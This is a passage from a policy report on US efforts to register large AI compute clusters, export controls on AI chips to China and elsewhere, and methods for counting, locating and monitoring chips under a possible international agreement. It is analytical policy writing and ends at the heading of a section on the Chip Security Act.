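Only two of the six, Google and Meta, are among the five largest owners of AI chips. The other three owners, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, are not on the list, though they owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The list matches the largest users of compute much better. It includes all five developers whose compute use Epoch AI estimates. The sixth company is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips.

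That makes sense for an accord about safety teams and audits, since developers decide how to train and test their models. An accord about counting chips would also need the cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe the capacity they rent, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle know what else is in the data centers and who the other customers are.

### Arguments for and against a register of large clusters

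A register would give the government early warning. Developers need chips before they can train a model, and a large data centre takes many months to plan and build. Officials who knew about new clusters in advance could ask who would use them while there was still time to set conditions.

The warning would be weaker for a cluster that already existed. Under the BIS proposal, companies would have listed their plans on April 15 and July 15. A company that decided on April 16 to start a run of 10²⁶ operations could have finished it on a cluster at the threshold by mid-May, two months before its next report. Officials would have known about the cluster but not the run. Requiring companies to report large runs before starting them would close this gap.

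Registration would also help regulators check what developers tell them. If a company reported that its largest run took 10²⁵ operations, and the register showed that it had rented 300,000 H100s for six months, officials would know it had enough computing power for about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The company might have used the chips for customers or experiments, but officials would have reason to ask. For this to work, the register would have to record each cluster's main users as well as its owner, which order 14110 did not require.

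The reporting burden is a weak objection as long as the threshold stays high. Even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was several times too low, the work would be trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips. The burden would matter more if officials lowered the threshold to a few hundred chips, because universities and small firms would then have to report.

A more serious concern is that a list of every large cluster, with its location and capacity, would help a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur choose targets. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, forbids publication unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defence, but that does not protect against hackers. The largest sites are already hard to hide, and researchers publish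 lists of them, so the main new risk would come from details that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as exact chip counts, customers and security measures.

The legal basis of the old scheme was also open to challenge. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know who could build such models and whether the models were safe. That argument is plausible for a survey of the industry but less convincing as a basis for permanent supervision of AI risks, especially for a company that sells nothing to the armed forces.

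Trump's revocation withdrew the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Act. A president could order a new survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Act in force, but a later president could cancel it just as quickly. A statute that expressly required registration would last longer and remove most of the doubt about authority.

The case for a register of clusters of 50,000 or more H100s is stronger than the case against it. Few companies would have to report, and laws that apply only to developers cannot provide the same information. The register would still miss smaller clusters, as well as chips that foreign companies hold abroad, which American officials can reach only through export rules.

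## US export rules that count chips held or rented abroad

Nearly every advanced AI chip sold outside China depends on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment. US export law covers products made with that technology even if the factory and the buyer are both abroad, so BIS can require a licence for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Until 2025, BIS mainly used this power to limit the speed of the chips foreign buyers could get, but since then it has also tried to limit the number.

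### Limits on each chip

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, and the rule did not limit how many of these Chinese companies could buy. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

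BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition about links a year later. Data-centre chips have since needed a licence if their TPP is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The H100's TPP of about 15,800 is far above both figures. Nvidia then designed the H20 to avoid the licence requirement, with about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. It sold the H20 in China without licences until the US government required them in April 2025.

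These rules applied regardless of quantity. A Chinese buyer needed a licence for a single H100 but not for 50,000 H20s. BIS wanted to keep advanced chips away from Chinese military and intelligence services, and believed that even a few would help them. A separate control on chips for Chinese supercomputers came closest to limiting quantity. BIS defined a supercomputer by its total speed in 64-bit arithmetic and the space it took up, so about 1,500 H100s in one hall would have qualified as one.

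Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). But the same company could rent the chips without a licence. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export law did not cover the sale of cloud computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

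### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer had its headquarters and how much computing power it wanted.

Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence or a limit. They had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would continue to refuse nearly all licence applications for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, faced numerical limits.

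The smallest limit was the annual exemption of about 1,700 H100s per buyer. The buyer had to own the chips and certify that it had not used up its allowance with other suppliers. Exporters had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

Larger purchases needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted. A government that gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised to as much as 100,000 H100s.

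Exempt shipments did not count towards the cap, so thirty companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year, for a total of 51,000, without using any of the country's cap. A government that wanted more chips than its cap allowed could have encouraged such purchases, although BIS would have seen the pattern in the exporters' notifications.

Data-centre companies that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance in each country where they operated. Converted from TPP, the allowance started at 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that these chips did not count towards the national cap either. A country with three approved operators could therefore have hosted about a million H100s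 by 2027, twenty times its cap.

Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. BIS allowed them to place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have placed 350,000 of them in India, for example, and more as its total grew.

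The Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Openly published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open model. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as open models improved, unlike the limits on chips.

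### Why BIS chose those numbers

BIS based the allowance for approved operators on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and on how fast it expected those clusters to grow. It set each quarter's figure at "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the leading clusters. BIS intended the exemption for small buyers to be well below what training an advanced model would take. It intended the national cap to let a country develop any model short of the frontier, and to give the country's data-centre companies a reason to seek approval and accept the security conditions.

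BIS underestimated how large clusters would become. Its allowance of 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 implies that it expected the leading clusters to be about that size at the end of 2025. Amazon's Indiana campus already had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s by then, and Colossus 2 has since reached about 1.5 million. An operator at its limit would therefore have been further behind in hardware than BIS intended.

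The allowance for the third quarter of 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, was 220,000 H100s, enough to do Astra's training run in about four months. An operator limited to that allowance would have had a much smaller cluster than the leaders, but it could have matched the run, though not the experiments behind it. It would therefore not necessarily have been a year behind in what it could train.

The national cap also fitted poorly with the restriction on model weights. BIS treated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as too dangerous to send to most countries. But 50,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in two months, so a country that had filled its cap could have trained a model that BIS would have barred American companies from sending there.

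### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Industry and several partner governments had protested. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, for instance, so the rule would have capped chips in Poland but not in Germany, even though both are in the EU's single market.

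The formal rescission took another 18 months, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad to a different place in the regulations, so some exporters could have concluded that the requirement had lapsed. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to sell to these companies. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

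BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including its caps, allowances and restriction on model weights. It kept the rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The draft with steps at 1,000 and 200,000 chips

In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that would have regulated purchases by size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It withdrew the draft before issuing a rule.

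Counting a named product is easier to understand than counting TPP, but people can disagree about what counts as one unit. Nvidia gives the name GB300 to a module with two B300 AI processors and an ordinary processor, but many people also use it for a single B300 in such a module. If the draft meant single processors, the upper step was equivalent to about 500,000 H100s by 8-bit speed or 760,000 by TPP. If it meant modules, those figures would double.

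Even on the lowest reading, the upper step was ten times the old national cap. A buyer just below the upper step could complete an Astra-sized training run in under two months. The lower step, equivalent to at least 2,500 H100s, was slightly higher than the Diffusion Rule's annual exemption.

By August, the administration was reportedly preparing a narrower rule on Chinese access to servers abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

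### H200 sales to China

The administration relaxed the rules for China while it was deciding on rules for the rest of the world. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a wider shift in this period from using export controls mainly for national security to using them as a tool of foreign policy.

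On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export these chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. Chinese buyers must explain how they will keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

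The rule caps shipments of each product to Chinese customers at half the volume shipped to American customers, and sets no fixed maximum. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000, ten times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have placed on Poland or India. Sales of the MI325X would count toward a separate limit. Each limit should stop growing once American customers switch to newer chips, because nearly all of those are too fast to qualify.

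BIS justified the 50% limit as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and to keep American customers from running short of chips. Because the limit restricts China's position relative to the United States, it would do little to keep China below the number of chips that a dangerous system requires.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Singapore. So far, Beijing has restricted these imports more than Washington has, which is why 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already counted toward any limit on shipments.

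### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them abroad. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre business with an office in Singapore, is one company suspected of selling Chinese companies this access.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places count too. In export law, "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by not asking who will use the chips.

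A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. That many B300s would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-processor racks. BIS says the rule targets computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models, but the threshold makes more sense for running them than for training them. At the ratio of copies to chips in the AI 2027 scenario, 760 H100s could run about 230 copies of a leading model. The same chips would take ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

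The law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley describes it as applying to the computing power that a data centre gives "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to the computing power given to Chinese "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 500 H100s in one building, neither would exceed the threshold alone, but the operator would need a licence if their use were combined.

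The threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources and balance work as a single system. Operators therefore cannot avoid it by splitting 2,000 chips among three connected buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

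A data centre may also need a licence after its chips arrive. If one in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator has to apply first. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy more American chips, but weaker for those that already have all they need.

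BIS exempted systems that recommend products or social media posts because it does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The same chips can also train a language model. Switching them to that purpose would require a licence, but this rule can be enforced only if someone notices the change.

Exporters also now need a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sales. The secretary can add other countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments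 that tolerate evasion.

In the earlier Malaysian example, the Singaporean operator that rents 60,000 H100s to a Chinese developer is at 79 times the threshold. Under the rule, it needs a licence to continue the rental and, because it is not American, another for any new chips it brings into Malaysia. Signing the contract through a Singaporean subsidiary no longer helps the developer, because the rule is based on the ultimate parent company.

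The rule took effect immediately, though BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the threshold. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

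The rule controls chips that have left the United States, so it apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li 2026) in DIGITIMES Asia.

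### Do the limits keep a buyer below an AGI-relevant number?

The table shows how long a buyer at each limit would need for two training runs, assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. It converts GB300s by their 8-bit speed and counts them as single processors.

| Limit | H100s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access, November 2026 | 760 | 10 years | nearly 100 years |
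| Diffusion Rule exemption, one year's purchases | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 44 years |
| Withdrawn draft, lower step | 2,500 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Diffusion Rule, national cap | 50,000 | 2 months | 18 months |
| Diffusion Rule, approved operator at end of 2026 | 270,000 | 11 days | 100 days |
| Withdrawn draft, upper step | 500,000 | 6 days | 54 days |
| H200 sales, if US customers had bought a million | 500,000 | 6 days | 54 days |

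The limits in the low thousands or below would keep a single buyer far from AGI with anything like today's methods. The limits of 270,000 and above would not, because they fall within the estimated range for the final training run of the first AGI, which is a few hundred thousand to a few million H100s for 100 days. The old national cap, which is in between, is too small for a developer trying to lead but close to the 66,000 to 120,000 H100s that a follower might need for a year of research and training to match Astra.

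Small limits are easier to get around by splitting rentals across data centres. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s in each of 100 unconnected data centres, for a total of 75,000, without any of the operators needing a licence. Connecting the sites for one large training run would probably make them "linked", if anyone discovered the connection. But most of a developer's research computing goes to experiments, many of which are small enough to run separately, as is the work of answering users. The developer would still have to find 100 suitable operators, and each would have to check who its customer was.

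The November rule also sets no upper limit on the number of chips BIS can approve. The threshold determines when data centres must ask for a licence, and BIS could approve 100,000 chips for a Chinese customer. How much computing power Chinese companies can rent will depend on BIS's licensing decisions as well as on the threshold.

### The debate over whether export controls slow China down

Supporters of the controls can point out that, at the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned less computing power than OpenAI alone was using. China's leading developers have also complained about the gap. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem.

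Chinese buyers' efforts to get around the controls are better evidence of the controls' effect than the gap itself, which could also result from American companies spending far more on data centres. Smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China, and Chinese developers have rented others in countries they would otherwise have had little reason to use. Companies would not accept the cost and legal risk if they could easily get equally good chips at home.

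The response to the November rule also suggests that it affects real demand. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators get licences.

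Critics argue that the controls help China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors to develop faster. Huang had a commercial interest, but later events partly support the argument. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, and Beijing has held back imports of H200s that Washington was willing to allow, which suggests that it doesn't expect to depend on American chips for long.

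The effect of restricting chip sales to China depends largely on how quickly Chinese factories can increase production. BIS has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2022, and in December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If those controls hold, Huawei cannot easily replace the missing Nvidia chips, and restricting sales leaves China with much less computing power. If they fail, American companies lose the Chinese market while China gets its chips from domestic factories.

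Both supporters and critics of the export controls can cite DeepSeek. It released R1 within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a shortage of chips did not keep it far behind. However, it used H800s that the 2022 rules had let it buy, and it had OpenAI's example to follow. The controls probably do more to stop Chinese companies from taking the lead than to stop them from catching up.

Restricting rentals could also move the computing elsewhere instead of preventing it. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them on servers abroad. They could then stay under the new rule's threshold by serving users from many small, unconnected sites. This would also move the largest training runs from data centres outside China, where American officials have some influence over the operator, to Chinese ones, where they have none.

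Despite the export rules, China as a whole had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting its companies' own chips and smuggled ones, which is within the range for the first AGI's final training run. That total includes 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggling amounts to more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The chips belong to many competing companies, and a large share are slower Huawei models that would be hard to combine with Nvidia's in one run. Even so, a determined government could probably pool several hundred thousand of them for a single project, and US export rules could not recover them.

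## How to check how many chips an actor has

Published estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China differ by hundreds of thousands, as many as some frontier training runs need. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need much more accurate counts. They would also need to know where the chips are and what they are computing, and each of these questions takes different evidence. Factory records can show that a company made a million chips, but not who has them now. If a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia, a location check will show only where the chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper on export controls from the think tank IAPS, similarly separates checks on a chip's location, its user and its use.

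### How many chips exist

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

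Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a data centre they monitor, and compare the records of the different companies involved. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered six million stacks to a packaging plant. The plant should be able to account for about a million chips, whether it sold them, stored them or threw them away. To hide 100,000 chips, it would have to falsify its own records and get its suppliers to falsify theirs.

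*How to Catch a GPU* rates this kind of tracking as technically sufficient today. If records proved unreliable, governments could halt production at the few plants that make these chips. A secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too big and complex to build unnoticed. The paper considers only technical feasibility, though. China makes its own AI chips, so its government would have to let inspectors into its factories or agree to close them.

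Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. It uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

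Sales records also go out of date when a buyer resells the chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, and thought BIS could do this under its existing powers.

### Where the chips are

The most direct method is to visit a data centre and check serial numbers against a list. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a visit shows only which chips were there that day, and it does not reveal undeclared sites.

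Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies over the internet. The chip holds a secret digital key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 1,500 kilometres, closer than any part of mainland China. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from southern China or over a slow connection from Malaysia. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem further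 away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. It concludes that chip makers could add the feature fairly cheaply, through software alone.

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favoured timed replies, which it calls ping-based verification, and found them more cost-effective than physical inspections, which it would use to follow up leads. A trusted outside body certified by BIS would run the servers, and a single organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise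 smugglers' costs, but it warned that they have significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

A missing reply proves very little, because the chip may be broken, in storage, cut off from the internet for security, or in the wrong country. If 2% of a million chips failed to reply, inspectors would have 20,000 cases to investigate. The method also works only for chips with the right software, so it would not cover Huawei's chips unless Huawei cooperated.

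Chips can also be diverted before anyone installs them. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose one smuggling route, but they do not help count chips.

Governments can search for undeclared data centres by looking for the power that large numbers of chips use and the heat they give off. The table uses figures from *How to Catch a GPU*; the counts of data centres are estimates from 2023.

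| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

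A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers (about 3% in the United States), so the towers stand out in satellite images. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

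Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. The local power company must also agree to share its records, and a government hiding a project could prevent that.

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it suggests that the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. As chips become more efficient, sites too small to recognise in satellite images will also hold more computing power.

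### What the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to find out whether it is answering users' questions or training a prohibited model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated how close various monitoring methods were to practical use in April 2026. Its "near-term" rating means a method needs more engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | Readiness |
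|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now |
| Software that recognises training from a cluster's activity | Ready where the operator cooperates; near-term if someone is trying to fool it |
| Checks on the identity of cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Ready for spotting large loads; near-term for identifying AI training |
| Meters inside the chip | Needs research; no working prototype |

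Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, on which chips and with what network connections. These records would reveal most large training runs on rented chips. They do not cover developers who own their data centres, and no single company can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

Recognition software tries to identify AI training from power use, network traffic and how busy the processors and memory are. In one study, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If prohibited runs are rare, however, most of the jobs it flags could be permitted ones. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were prohibited training runs and the software were wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind, it would flag nine or ten of the prohibited runs and about 50 permitted jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training as something else.

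Power use alone is even weaker evidence of what a cluster is computing. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw power in a similar way, and no published study has measured how often monitors would confuse them with AI training.

Inspectors could also ask a developer to declare everything its chips did, then rerun random parts of the work to check whether the results match. They could compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 65 million, the missing 7 million equal nearly 10,000 chips running all month. Some of the gap will be idle time, so inspectors would need power or network measurements to tell idle chips from chips running undeclared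 jobs.

A meter inside each chip would make this accounting much easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which lets the chip run only while it has an unspent allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect physically, but if someone breaks into it, the whole system fails.
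- The performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults.

The review cites an estimate that chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips had them. Even if work had started in April 2026, meters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. But in their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

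Until meters exist, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment attached to the outside of the machines. If these leave doubt, *How to Catch a GPU* proposes switching the chips off and monitoring that they stay off. This is reliable and needs little new technology, but it also stops all the chips' harmless work, so governments would be reluctant to agree to it.

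### How many chips can go missing

The number of undeclared chips depends on the share that inspectors can track and on how many chips there are:

undeclared chips = (1 − share tracked) × world stock

If the world stock were 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number in operation at the end of 2025, tracking 99% of them would leave 150,000 undeclared. With a stock of 40 million, a reasonable estimate for autumn 2026, it would leave 400,000.

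| Share tracked | Undeclared, if the stock is 15 million | Undeclared, if the stock is 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 78% (the share traced from public sources) | 3.3 million | 8.8 million |
| 95% | 750,000 | 2 million |
| 99% | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| 99.9% | 15,000 | 40,000 |

At 40% of peak speed, 150,000 H100s could match the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra in six months, and 400,000 could do so in a little over two months. A system that tracks nearly all chips can therefore still miss enough of them for a frontier training run.

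To keep the undeclared total below 100,000, inspectors would have to track 99.3% of 15 million chips or 99.75% of 40 million. If the stock of 40 million doubled every year for three more years, they would have to track 99.97%. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

It is also hard to know what share of chips inspectors have tracked. Suppose governments have declared 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the best estimate of the world stock is 40 million, plus or minus 10%. The number undeclared could be from zero to 4.4 million. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chip makers are mostly wider than plus or minus 10%, so outside estimates are not accurate enough to show that an agreement has reached 99% coverage. Only factory records could come close to the accuracy needed.

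### Why scattered chips are less useful

The total number of missing chips overstates the danger if they belong to many owners or sit in many buildings. A government with 150,000 undeclared chips in a single data centre could start training a frontier model immediately, but a thousand companies with 150 each are very unlikely to train one together.

Spreading chips across distant sites also slows training. If several sites train a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, in the ordinary way, they exchange about 2 terabytes after every training step. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that takes 160 seconds, while the calculations in a step usually take only a few seconds, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time. If the DiLoCo method reduced communication 500-fold at this scale, as it did for small models, the delay would average a third of a second per step,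 and spreading out the chips would slow training much less.

Hiding 150,000 H100s would still take a lot of work. A single site holding all of them would draw about 150 megawatts and be easy to spot in satellite images. Fifteen sites of 10,000 would each be near the limit of what can be reliably recognised in those images. A hundred and fifty sites of 1,000 would look ordinary, but the owner would have to equip, connect and staff 150 buildings, and anyone involved could report the project.

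Scattering chips across sites does little to stop an actor from running small experiments or a finished model. At the ratio of copies to chips in the AI 2027 scenario, 150,000 H100s could run 45,000 copies of a leading model. An agreement meant to address the risk of stolen models would therefore have to treat scattered chips as seriously as a single cluster.

### Estimates of chips diverted to China

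The scale of smuggling shows how many chips can escape the present controls. CSET calls it "indisputable" that companies and individuals are diverting AI chips to China, but says the exact amount is unknown. Estimates based on three kinds of evidence differ widely.

The lowest estimate comes from customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 smuggled chips worth $300 million had reached Russia, which is about $37,500 per chip. At that price, the Malaysian gap amounts to roughly 85,000 chips. This estimate covers only shipments from Malaysia, and some of the gap may come from differences in how the two customs services keep records.

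Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through all routes by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's more recent estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts converts to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Much of the difference could be due to growth during 2026, since the estimates equal 3.3% and 3.5% of the world's stock at their respective dates. If both are about right, smuggling alone would have kept a worldwide tracking system from covering 97% of that stock.

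In October 2026, Nvidia called the chip diversion that governments and journalists had found "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which smuggled chips had more than half as much computing power as all the chips legally supplied to Chinese companies.

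Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

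### The Chip Security Act

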